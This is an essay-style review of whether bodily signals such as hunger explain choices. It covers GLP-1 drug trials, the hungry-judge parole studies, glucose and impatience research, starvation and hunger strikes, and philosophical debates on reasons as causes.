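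Some patients probably guessed which treatment they were getting. Nausea affected 57% of those on semaglutide and 7% of those on placebo, and five people left the placebo group because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere. False reporting is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a blood marker of recent drinking fell in the semaglutide group and stayed level in the placebo group. The placebo group's unchanged marker also suggests that they cut down less than they said. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug's maker, was one of the funders, but Klausen and colleagues report that no funder had a role in the study.

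Earlier results were mixed. A 26-week trial of exenatide, another GLP-1 drug, found no overall effect on heavy drinking days in 127 patients, although *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* reports that the drug weakened the brain's response to pictures of alcohol. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that only 58 patients finished the trial. Drinking did fall among the 30 patients with obesity, which is why Klausen and colleagues recruited only people with obesity for the semaglutide trial. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave a low dose of semaglutide to people not seeking treatment, and those on the drug drank less in a laboratory test and reported less craving. Semaglutide probably reduces drinking in people with obesity, but it is unclear whether it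 does in others.

If GLP-1 is a hunger signal, the drug might reduce drinking by reducing the desire for anything that supplies energy, since alcohol contains about seven kilocalories per gram. In the Copenhagen trial, semaglutide cut drinking by about 470 grams of alcohol a month more than placebo did. That is about 110 kilocalories a day, or a fifth of what the patients drank at the start. This is not far from the 24% to 30% reduction in what people ate at lunch in Tronieri's semaglutide trial. But a drug that weakened the desire for rewards in general could also reduce drinking and eating by similar proportions.

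Cigarettes could help separate these explanations, because they contain no calories. Klausen and colleagues found no effect on smoking, which fits the calorie explanation, but only 31 of their patients smoked, and the confidence interval ran from nearly four fewer cigarettes a day to almost three more. Nausea may also explain why patients drank less, though it was mostly temporary and the reduction in drinking lasted. Patients on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more, but this may just mean that some people respond more strongly to the drug in every way.

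So although people usually think of GLP-1 as a hunger signal, it may do more than that in the brain. A single signal that affects the wants for both cake and wine fits the reductionist's hope of explaining many wants with a few simple signals. But it also weakens the idea that each want signals a particular bodily shortage, since these patients were not short of alcohol.

### Do people lose pleasure as well as appetite?

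The evidence so far suggests that the drugs reduce people's desire for food more than their enjoyment of it. This matters because if the drugs weaken rewards in general, they might leave people listless. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, a review, concludes that people eat less and crave less without a marked fall in how much they like food. But enjoyment can fall too, and *Targeting Multiple Gut‐Brain Pathways in Obesity* describes a trial in which 30 people with obesity rated food as less pleasant after breakfast when they took semaglutide.

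Some patients taking GLP-1 drugs say that food tastes different or has become less enjoyable. Du, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy*, argue that doctors should not treat all such reports as changes in taste. A person may taste chocolate as before but enjoy it less, or enjoy it as much as ever but no longer think of buying it. They find no consistent evidence that the drugs impair basic taste.

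Average mood does not seem to suffer. Psychological health improved slightly more with semaglutide than with placebo in the Copenhagen trial, although overall quality of life did not. Hendershot and colleagues found no significant effect on depression scores, and Wharton and colleagues found better mood at weeks 20 and 52. But weight loss itself could improve mood and hide a small loss of pleasure. The Copenhagen trial also excluded people with severe mental disorders, who might be more vulnerable. Fatigue, which could look like a loss of motivation, was reported by 32% of its semaglutide group and 19% of its placebo group. A better test would measure how hard people will work for rewards such as music or money before and during treatment.

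### Losing a want, or getting one's own wants back

For *Patient Experiences With GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, De Vere Hunt, Ramirez-Posada and colleagues interviewed 30 adults from 15 American states who were taking these drugs or had taken them. In *Quieting the Food Noise*, Handler (2026) reports what some of them said. One recalled, "My whole world was around food", and described eating when bored, sad or upset. Another said they no longer felt the "almost frenzied" urge that had made it hard to leave the kitchen.

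These people had plainly lost a want, but few of those quoted seem to miss it. "The eating isn't telling me what to do," one participant said. On this description, the drug removed an urge to eat that had been getting in the way of what the person wanted. The participants were volunteers, and people who feel better may be more willing to talk about it. They also described limits to what the drugs did for them. One said that they now had to shop, plan and cook differently, and several stopped taking the drugs because of side effects.

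The drug cannot have created people's desire to start taking it. In these accounts, people had decided to lose weight before their first injection, while their appetite still pushed them to eat, and some put up with vomiting and high bills to continue. A reductionist could attribute that decision to another bodily signal, such as discomfort or the fear of illness, but the GLP-1 trials provide no evidence of one. A change in appetite does not explain every decision to stop, either. One participant lost 70 pounds in about four months and then gave up the drug to pay for tuition.

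## Does hunger sway decisions that are not about food, and can people overrule it?

Some people on GLP-1 drugs say their appetite used to feel like a command. If hunger is that powerful, it might also affect decisions unrelated to food, such as whether a judge lets someone out of prison.

### Judges before lunch

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges decided 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and stopped for a mid-morning snack and for lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each break, but the share fell almost to zero before the next break. When the researchers described this pattern and two other possibilities to 16 parole board members, none of them picked the true one.

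The finding became known as the story of the hungry judge, but nobody measured the judges' hunger. Danziger and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of eating and resting, because the judges did both in every break. They lean towards mental fatigue as the explanation. A tired judge may take the easier option and leave the prisoner in prison, and refusals took about two minutes less than approvals. Two other details also fit fatigue better than hunger. Approvals fell even during the first session, which usually ended at around ten in the morning, when a judge who had eaten breakfast was probably not very hungry. The number of cases since the break also predicted rulings better than the number of minutes, but this is weak evidence because the two rose together so closely.

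Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the cases were not heard in random order. People involved in the hearings, including a judge, told them that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each session, and these prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the trend was still as steep.

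Glöckner objects that sensible scheduling could produce much of the pattern. He simulated a judge who is unaffected by hunger or fatigue but avoids starting a long case just before a break. Approvals take longer than refusals, so with five minutes left, only 12% of approvals would still fit, compared with 46% of refusals. Since the real judges approved 36% of all requests, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be approvals. The simulated judge leaves the long cases until after the break, which raises the approval rate then. His approval rate fell about as sharply as the real judges' did.

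This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about a case until it began. The fall disappeared when Glöckner removed the guessing, but it came back when he let each ruling slightly resemble the one before and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done.

The size of the effect alone is suspicious. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists usually call large. When 23 laboratories jointly tested whether mental effort weakens later self-control, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. In Nautilus' *Impossibly hungry judges*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect this large and that people should dismiss the finding. His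 argument is a good reason to reject the original number, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

Newer data suggest that a prisoner's place in the queue affects the ruling. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected 804 further parole rulings from the same setting. Approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. After adjustment for the prisoner's record and other factors, each later place in the queue reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points for ten places.

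Meier and colleagues also tested the critics' explanations. Prisoners who appeared later did have lawyers less often, but the decline occurred both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. Cases at the start of a session were no longer than cases at the end, contrary to Glöckner's explanation, and leaving out the last five minutes of each session made little difference. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study, so an independent team should still repeat the work in another country. Some support comes from a bank where an electronic system gave credit officers their cases in effectively random order. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* argues that neither objection to the parole study applies there.

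The order of cases probably affects judges, but by less than the famous figures suggest. It is still unknown whether hunger contributes. Meier and colleagues list hunger as one possible cause, alongside fatigue and bad mood. To find out, researchers could give some judges a break with food and others an equally long break without it.

### Low blood sugar and the will to work

Experiments that change people's blood sugar or keep them from eating are a better guide to what hunger does. Orquin and Kurzban (2016), in *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making*, combined 42 studies and found that people with low blood sugar were willing to pay more and work harder for food, but less willing to pay or work for anything else. They also relied more on intuition, though only in decisions unrelated to food. This pattern differs from the prediction of a popular theory that self-control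 runs on blood sugar, so that a person with low blood sugar would make worse decisions about everything.

This looks more like a change of priorities than a brain running out of fuel. Hunger might contribute to the parole results in the same way. If low glucose makes people less willing to work at a task unrelated to food, a hungry judge might be more likely to choose the ruling that takes less effort. But supporting this explanation would require evidence that the judges' glucose fell enough between breaks to have this effect.

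A later meta-analysis by Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist, *A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, found a similar divide for risk. Low glucose made people take more risks over food but not, on average, over other rewards, although results for other rewards varied. People became more willing to gamble on how much food they would get, but not to eat food that might harm them. Orquin and colleagues explain this with a rule from research on foraging animals. Under this rule, a bird that needs ten seeds to survive the night should ignore a safe supply of eight and gamble on getting twelve.

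Hunger does not always make decisions worse. The Psychonomic Society's *Grab a Snickers* describes a game in which people could either repeat choices that had just earned a reward or plan ahead using what they knew of the rules. Hungry players repeated successful choices more often, planned about as much as before, and earned more.

How a person's body handles glucose may affect decisions even when hunger does not vary. Fleming, Stasiak and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolism and the Mind*, gave 48 people a glucose drink after an overnight fast and then had them play a learning game. Those whose blood glucose rose higher and for longer gave more weight to their most recent wins, but they did not score better or worse overall. The correlation is moderate, the group was small, and age or general health could explain the result, but it hints that bodily signals affect learning about rewards other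 than food.

### Hunger and impatience

*Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (Skrynka and Vincent, 2019) measured how much hunger affects choices about food and other rewards. Fifty volunteers visited the laboratory twice, once after a ten-hour fast and once after eating within the previous two hours. Each time they chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The larger reward was ten chocolate bars, £20 or 20 song downloads. Hungry people have some reason to want money sooner because it can buy food, but songs don't relieve hunger.

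The researchers described each person's impatience with a standard formula,

V = R ÷ (1 + kD)

where R is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now. A larger k means more impatience. The reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k days. For chocolate, this half-life fell from 35 days after eating to 3 days after fasting. It fell from about 90 days to 40 for money, and from about 40 to 12 for music. Putting these figures into the formula shows what a reward promised in a week would be worth to a typical volunteer today.

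| Reward in a week | Worth now, after eating | Worth now, after fasting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chocolate bars | 8.3 bars | 3.0 bars |
| £20 | £18.60 | £17.00 |
| 20 songs | 17.0 songs | 12.8 songs |

Hunger made people much more impatient about chocolate (an effect of 1.30 standard deviations) and somewhat more impatient about money (0.63) and music (0.62). On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the change for money and music averaged about a quarter of the change for chocolate. For a decision about £20, that is roughly £1.60.

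The rewards were imaginary, and the volunteers knew when they had fasted, so some may have answered as they thought a hungry person should. Other experiments have produced different results. In *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, de Ridder and colleagues (2014) found that hungry people were more patient about large sums of money, with no clear difference for smaller ones. Skrynka and Vincent note that the hungry group in that study was also more patient about food, which is strange, and that the hungry and non-hungry groups were made up of different people. The hungry group might have been more patient to begin with.

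Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, reviewed studies of people and animals deprived of food, sleep, drugs and other things. They calculated 54 effects from 23 studies and found no consistent pattern, even among studies of the same kind of deprivation. They also observe that researchers who say deprivation makes people impatient tend to cite the same two experiments, one on opioids and one on nicotine, which found large effects. Hunger plausibly has a large effect on impatience for food and a smaller one on impatience for other rewards, but the smaller effect needs to be replicated with real money.

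### Hungry and angry

Hunger could also affect decisions by changing a person's mood. In *Hangry in the field*, Swami, Hochstöger and colleagues (2022) asked 64 adults, most of them Austrian women, to rate their hunger and feelings on their phones five times a day for three weeks. When people were hungrier than usual, they were angrier and more irritable. On scales from 0 to 100, a 50-point rise in hunger was associated with rises of about 8 points in irritability and 5 in anger.

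This study has the same weakness as the glucose study by Kaduk and colleagues, because people rated hunger and mood at the same time. A larger diary study, *Associations between Hunger and Psychological Outcomes* (de Rivaz, Swendsen and colleagues, 2022), reduces this problem by comparing hunger with later mood. It followed 748 adults in Lausanne for a week. Hunger did not predict anger, sadness or anxiety four hours later, though people who had been hungrier felt slightly more active and lively afterwards.

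Both studies could be right. Most people have eaten within four hours of being hungry, so a short temper at noon may well be gone by four. If the meeting runs until two o'clock, the sandwich buyer may snap at a colleague, or accept a worse plan because it ends the discussion. Hunger would then be affecting decisions that are not about food, but the effects are small enough that the buyer's opinion of the plan would probably matter more.

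### Six months of hunger in Minnesota

The people in these experiments had missed a meal or two. People who went hungry for months, and had some choice about it, are a better test of whether hunger can control a person.

In November 1944 the physiologist Ancel Keys began a study at the University of Minnesota with 36 young conscientious objectors who volunteered to starve so that doctors could learn how to feed people in Europe after the war. Keys and colleagues describe the results in *The Biology of Human Starvation* (1950). After three months of normal eating, the researchers cut the men's food by about half for six months and had them walk 22 miles a week. The men lost about a quarter of their body weight.

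They became preoccupied with food. They read cookbooks, collected recipes, licked their plates and stretched small meals out for as long as they could. Many lost interest in sex, in their studies and in one another's company. This resembles the pattern Orquin and Kurzban found for low glucose, in which people valued food more and nearly everything else less, but it was much more extreme.

Yet hunger, which largely determined what the men thought about for six months, had much less control over whether they ate. Most kept to the diet in a city full of food. Some did not, and the researchers left four men out of their main results, partly because of secret eating. After the early lapses, the men could leave the laboratory only with a companion, so it is hard to tell how much each man's resolve kept him to the diet and how much he lacked the chance to break it. Their hunger had not gone away,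 and when they could eat freely again, many ate far more than before the study and still felt unsatisfied.

### The hunger strike of 1981

In 1981 Irish republican prisoners in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland refused food, demanding that the British government treat them as political prisoners. Ten of them died after fasts of 46 to 73 days, although staff continued to bring meals to their cells.

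The strikers' refusal to eat is about the clearest evidence possible that an energy deficit does not control what a person does. It is weaker evidence that people can resist felt hunger, because people who stop eating altogether often report that the sensation fades after the first few days, when the body has switched to burning mainly fat. The Minnesota volunteers, who got two small meals a day, may have felt hungrier than the strikers did in the later weeks of their fast. But the strikers had to get through those first days, and all of them knew that a meal would save their lives.

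### Did another drive win?

A reductionist can answer that in both cases hunger was strong, but another drive was stronger. On this view, the Minnesota volunteers would have been ashamed to let the others down, and the prisoners were loyal to their comrades or wanted the standing that a martyr has in the republican movement. In the scheme of *The Mind in the Wheel*, other governors outvoted the hunger governor.

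This explanation could be true, but it fits any outcome equally well. Whether a prisoner fasts until he dies or eats on the tenth day, we can say that the stronger drive won, loyalty in the first case and hunger in the second. As with Harlow's manipulation drive, the only evidence for the winning drive is the behaviour it was meant to explain.

Hunger does not have this problem because researchers can measure it before anyone acts. They can count the hours since a person's last meal, take a blood sample or ask for a rating, and then predict how much the person will eat. These predictions are often poor, as the earlier evidence on appetite ratings showed, but they are useful because they can be tested and found wrong. In mice, researchers can also switch hunger on by activating the AgRP neurons. If loyalty is a drive in the same sense, researchers should be able to measure each man's loyalty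 at the start, predict who will stop first, and change the outcome by raising or lowering that loyalty.

The companion rule in Minnesota comes close to an accidental test of whether shame kept the men to their diet. If it did, having someone watch them should have helped. But a companion could also physically stop a man from going to the bakery, and Keys had no comparison group whose members went out alone.

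### Circuits for company

Neuroscientists have begun to find social needs they can measure independently. In 2016 Gillian Matthews, Kay Tye and colleagues studied dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, in mice. These neurons had stronger incoming connections after the mice had spent a day alone. Activating the neurons with light made mice seek company, but the mice also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests that the activation was unpleasant. Silencing the neurons removed the extra sociability that mice normally show after isolation.

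In 2025, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard described a closer parallel to hunger. It found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, one active while a mouse is alone and the other when it rejoins its companions. The first group promotes the search for company, and the second seems to signal that the mouse has had enough. Touch was essential, since mice that could see, hear and smell others through a barrier still behaved as if they had been alone.

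Some evidence also comes from people. In a 2020 study by Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues, 40 adults spent ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. After fasting, part of the midbrain responded more to pictures of food. After isolation, the same region responded more to pictures of people enjoying themselves together, especially in volunteers who said they craved company.

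These findings make the reductionist's reply more plausible. The need for company does seem to build up when an animal is alone, to feel bad, and to fade when the animal has company again. Researchers can detect this need without observing the animal's choices, so they could test whether it or hunger has more influence on what the animal chooses. In one such test, reported in 2016, Burnett, Li and colleagues found that mice chose food over company when they were hungry or when researchers activated their AgRP neurons.

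But loyalty is different from a need for company. A mouse's need for company ends when it touches another mouse. The prisoners could have eaten and still had human contact, and some of the men they were loyal to had already died on the strike. The volunteers in Minnesota starved partly to help Europeans they would never meet. The desire for status is just as hard to explain this way. Researchers in China led by Hailan Hu have made mice win contests for rank by activating neurons at the front of the brain, but this shows how a mouse wins and is little evidence of whether it wants a higher rank the way it wants food.

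A fair test in people could start with a simpler motive than loyalty, such as the desire for company. Volunteers could go without both food and company for a day while researchers measured how strongly they craved each, and then choose between lunch alone and an hour with friends but no food. If the earlier measurements predicted the choices, "another drive won" would be a real explanation of them. To extend that explanation to the men in the Maze, researchers would have to say what bodily quantity their loyalty kept in range and how to measure it before a man refused any food.

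## If a bodily signal explains a choice, did the person act for a reason?

The prisoners in the Maze gave a political reason for refusing food. Someone who leaves a meeting to buy a sandwich has reasons too. They are hungry, the café is open and they have a long drive ahead. A full physiological account of that lunch would describe hormones, neurons and leg muscles, and could leave out the drive. That omission alone would not show that physiology fully explains the choice, or that the reasons are just a story the person tells about it.

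The neuroscientist Sam Harris writes of choosing coffee over tea, "The choice was made for me by events in my brain" (quoted in List and Menzies, 2017, *My brain made me do it*). The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the most careful argument for this kind of conclusion.

### The exclusion argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the argument as four principles that are each plausible but seem unable to all be true. Applied to the sandwich, they are:

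1. The person left the meeting because they wanted lunch and believed the café was open.
2. Leaving is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough to bring it about. Here that cause is the state of the person's brain at one o'clock.
3. The want and the belief are not identical to that brain state.
4. An event cannot have a sufficient cause and another cause at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish.

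Philosophers usually support the third principle by pointing out that creatures with different brains can want the same thing. A shark and a person can both be hungry for fish, though their neurons are doing different things. The exception in the fourth principle does not apply, because the want depends on the brain state, roughly as a printed picture depends on its dots. So if the last three principles are true, the first is false, and the person's reason had no effect on what they did.

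Kim's solution is to give up the third principle and identify mental causes with physical ones. The reason could then help cause the choice, but this would not show that the reason was a simple bodily signal. The brain state identified with the reason would still have to include whatever makes up the belief that the café is open.

The argument also gives less support than it first appears to for the claim that a hormone, rather than hunger, caused the choice. It rules out only rival causes that act at the same time, and allows one cause to lead to another. Ghrelin that rose before one o'clock could have made the person hungry, and the hunger could then have made them leave.

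The argument may also count against hunger as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that it threatens the causal role of any property that can take more than one physical form, including those that biologists and geologists study. AgRP activity is such a property, because many different patterns of firing would count as the same level of activity. If the exact physical state of the brain leaves a belief about the café with no causal role, it leaves AgRP activity with none either. Anyone who claims that hunger, and not the person's reasons, explains the lunch therefore needs a different argument.

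### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that reasons were not causes. They held that giving a person's reason makes sense of an action by describing it in a new way, as when we learn that a driver who raised an arm was signalling. Donald Davidson replied in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that this leaves something out, because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason.

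Suppose the sandwich buyer also wants to miss a dull presentation that starts at five past one. They now have two reasons to leave, and either would make sense of their leaving. If they left only because of the presentation, their hunger was not why they went. Davidson argues that this "because" is causal, so the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. He takes a reason to consist of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind.

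On this account, a bodily signal can supply part of a reason. Felt hunger is a favourable attitude towards eating, and together with the belief about the café it makes up an ordinary reason to go there. But a signal can also influence a choice without being part of any reason the person has. If hunger made a judge slightly more likely to refuse parole, it would help to explain the ruling, but the judge would not have refused parole in order to get lunch. The same goes for the men who rejected more unfair offers after taking a supplement. Only this second kind of influence should worry someone who thinks they acted for the reasons they gave.

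Davidson's answer to exclusion is that the want and the brain event are one event, described in psychological or physiological terms, so there is no second cause to exclude. Critics object that this lets the event cause the action but doesn't show that the reason matters. When a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word, the sound breaks the glass and the word's meaning is irrelevant. Perhaps the brain event likewise moves the legs through its physical properties, and its being a want for lunch is irrelevant. Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them. Most philosophers have found this unsatisfying, and it does seem to avoid the question of whether the person would have gone to the café if the event had not been a want for lunch.

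### The pigeon and the scarlet target

Stephen Yablo took up that question in 1992 with an example about a pigeon. In the version given in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), the pigeon, Sophie, has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet color was enough to make her peck, but calling it the cause would be misleading, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo holds that the cause was the target's redness. On his view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what mattered and leave out what did not.

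*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2009) uses a drug example to show that a proposed cause can be too general or too specific. Suppose any dose of at least 150 milligrams cures an illness, and a patient takes exactly 150 and recovers. The cause of the recovery was a dose of at least 150 milligrams. "A dose above 50" is too general, since 100 would have failed, and "a dose of exactly 150" is too specific, since 200 would also have worked.

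They turn this into a two-part test. A cause makes a difference to an effect if the effect would occur whenever the cause did, in circumstances much like the actual ones, and would not occur if the cause were absent. One of their examples comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded neurons that encode where a monkey intends to reach. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets the monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same rate. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence that encoded the same intention, the monkey would presumably still have reached for the same piece of fruit. The intention therefore passes both parts of the test, but the exact sequence fails the second.

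If people are like Sophie, the sandwich buyer's reason corresponds to red and their exact brain state to scarlet. But the test does not always identify the reason as the cause. If Sophie's trainer had taught her to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would have been the cause. Similarly, if the buyer would have stayed in the meeting had their want and belief taken a slightly different physical form, the exact brain state would be the cause. List and Menzies treat this as a matter for experiment, which seems right. Lunch plans probably don't depend on such small physical differences, since people keep them for hours while their brains change constantly.

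### What would have changed the choice?

James Woodward's theory of causation makes the same idea practical. Roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention that changes the first, without affecting the second by some other route, would change the second. Researchers try to make such interventions when they silence AgRP neurons with light or randomly assign people to semaglutide.

In a simple hypothetical case, a sandwich buyer has no plans to drive. High ghrelin makes this buyer hungry, although Borer doubts that normal levels cause hunger in real people. Hunger makes the buyer leave the meeting, and their belief about whether the café is open determines where they go. If they think it is closed, they use a vending machine.

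| What changes | Ghrelin | Felt hunger | Believes café is open | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High | Yes | Yes | Goes to the café |
| Ghrelin falls, and hunger with it | Low | No | Yes | Stays in the meeting |
| Ghrelin falls, but hunger remains | Low | Yes | Yes | Goes to the café |
| Hunger goes, but ghrelin stays high | High | No | Yes | Stays in the meeting |
| Only the belief changes | High | Yes | No | Goes to the vending machine |

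The buyer left the meeting instead of staying because they were hungry. Without the hunger they would have stayed, whereas changing the belief would not have kept them there. Ghrelin also caused them to leave, but only by making them hungry, so lowering it would have had no effect if the hunger remained. The belief explains why they went to the café and not the vending machine. Once they were hungry, ghrelin made no difference to where they went. Ghrelin does explain why they were hungry at one o'clock, and the belief plays no part in that.

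A physiologist and the buyer can therefore give different causes without disagreeing, because they may be answering different questions. They would disagree if the buyer claimed to have left the meeting because of the belief. That claim would be false in this example, and an experimenter could show it.

The real buyer also had a long drive, which would have taken them to the café even if they hadn't been hungry, just as hunger would have without the drive. Removing either one alone would not have changed the choice, so neither passes the simple test. List and Menzies set such cases aside as needing a more refined analysis. They are also an exception to Kim's principle, because the hunger and the plan are separate causes that happened to coincide. Such cases are common, and "I was hungry, and I had a long drive" describes this one well.

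### Kim's answer

Kim does not think these tests find causes in the sense that matters. In his view, a real cause must produce its effect, as one billiard ball moves another, and not merely make a difference to it. For example, a knife's shadow may fall across someone's arm as the knife cuts it. Without the shadow there would have been no wound, because there would have been no knife, but the shadow did not cut the arm. Wanting lunch might likewise accompany the brain state that moves the legs without moving them itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "freeloader" problem.

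Moving a lamp can remove a knife's shadow while the knife still cuts, which shows that the shadow doesn't do the cutting. But nobody can remove the buyer's belief about the café and leave their brain exactly as it was. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2010 that Woodward's test therefore cannot show that beliefs cause anything. Woodward replied that a fair test should not require holding the brain state fixed, since that is impossible.

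Woodward's reply is persuasive, because Baumgartner's demand would rule out too much. List and Menzies describe a flask that breaks when the water in it boils. No one could stop the boiling and leave every molecule moving as before, yet we still say that the boiling broke the flask. Kim could answer that the molecules produced the break and that talk of boiling is a convenient summary, but then talk of hunger and ghrelin would be one too.

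List and Menzies also object that nobody has clearly explained what production is, and they note that randomised experiments test for difference-making. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Kim's stricter notion to deny that reasons cause choices, but not to deny that bodily signals do. The semaglutide trials, for example, showed that changing the drug changes how much people eat. Tracing a signal from a gut cell to the vagus nerve comes closer to showing production, but no one has traced such a path all the way to a decision to leave a meeting.

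The dispute continues. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that proportionality cannot solve the exclusion problem for mental causes. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) finds two problems with List and Menzies's test but tries to solve them with a version closer to Yablo's. Still, on the difference-making view, reasons can be causes in the same sense as the signals researchers study.

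### What set off the act, and what built the habit

Fred Dretske approached the problem by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines a triggering cause as an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever made the trigger have that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with his thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68°F triggers the heater, but the fall turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because of how someone wired the thermostat.

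In the sandwich case, a pang of hunger at one o'clock might be the trigger. Earlier lunches helped link that pang to a left turn towards the café. Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that beliefs come to influence behaviour in a similar way. During learning, a brain state comes to control movement because it reliably indicates something about the world, such as that the café is open. The physiological explanation is then compatible with the one that cites the belief, because physiology explains what set off the movement and the belief's content helps explain why the brain state leads to that movement.

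Ludwig's objections to this are strong. He asks us to imagine a person who has existed for only five minutes. This person has had no time to learn, but we could still explain what they did by their reasons. The same doubt arises in a more ordinary case, where a colleague mentions just before lunch that a better café has opened next door. The buyer may then turn right for the first time, although no earlier lunch linked that belief to a right turn. The effect of a belief also depends on what else a person believes and wants. A buyer who owed the café's owner money would stay away because they believed it was open.

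In Dretske's theory, a brain state gets its content as a belief by coming to control a movement for the right reason. Ludwig argues that the state's being a belief cannot explain how it came to control the movement, because it already controls the movement by the time it is a belief.

These objections count more against Dretske's theory of belief than against his distinction, which is useful for thinking about bodily signals. The buyer could have learned to like this café years ago because of a gut signal that plays little part in today's visit. Or hunger could prompt today's visit without explaining why the buyer prefers this café to another. An experiment that shows a signal playing one of these roles does not show that it plays the other.

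### Does every motive need a desire?

The reasons in the examples so far have included something the person wants. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, they always do. Michael Smith gave the theory its best-known modern defence in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He argues that a reason that moves someone to act consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

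Smith's argument depends on a difference in "direction of fit" between beliefs and desires. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires dispose people to change the world to fit what they want. If the buyer sees a "closed" sign, they should stop believing that the café is open, but if they notice that they have no sandwich, they should still want one and go to get it. Smith argues that being motivated means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that works as a desire does. A belief alone would therefore not motivate the buyer to get a sandwich.

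Even if this theory is right that every motive needs a desire, a reductionist still has to show that every desire is a bodily signal or comes from one. Bodily signals seem a natural source of desires, but the theory does not limit what people can desire or where their desires come from. A desire in Smith's sense is a disposition to act, and the person need not feel it. Davidson's list of favourable attitudes includes moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. The Maze prisoners' wish for political status would also count as a desire.

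Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some desires, which he calls "motivated", come from reasons. In his example, lack of food produces hunger but is not the person's reason for being hungry. If the person then looks in the fridge, finds nothing appetising and wants to go shopping, their hunger gives them a reason for that new desire.

Nagel made a more radical claim about planning for the future. Suppose the buyer is not hungry at one o'clock but sees that they will be at four, with nowhere to stop for food. Nagel thought this prospect can itself give them a reason to eat now. We can say that they want to eat, but they want to because they see that reason, and we do not need to add a separate desire for comfort later on. A Humean would reply that the forecast would not move someone who did not care how they felt at four, so the buyer must already have had a desire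 for later comfort.

It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this, because both sides expect the buyer to eat at one o'clock. The answer matters little for the reduction claim, since a forecast moves the buyer on either view.

### Goals as patterns, people as causes

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to search the brain for one particular thing that is the desire. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argued that we are right to describe something as having beliefs and goals when doing so lets us predict its behaviour reliably. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered some shares. If they did not see that he could have placed the same order with many different movements, they would have missed a real pattern. Similarly, if the sandwich buyer is told that the café has just shut, a colleague who knows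 no neuroscience can predict that the buyer will look for lunch elsewhere.

A description in terms of wants and beliefs can fit a simple device too. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives the example of a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" that closing a switch will achieve it. Dennett was willing to say something similar. Such a description adds a great deal when applied to people but little when applied to a thermostat, because a few words about a switch would predict everything the thermostat does.

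In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. We could predict what it says very well by treating it as having beliefs and goals, yet it does no reasoning. This is a problem for any view on which acting for a reason only requires being predictable in this way. No real machine could store such a list, so the example is a poor reason to doubt that people have goals. But it suggests that acting for a reason depends on what goes on inside a person as well as on how well we can predict them.

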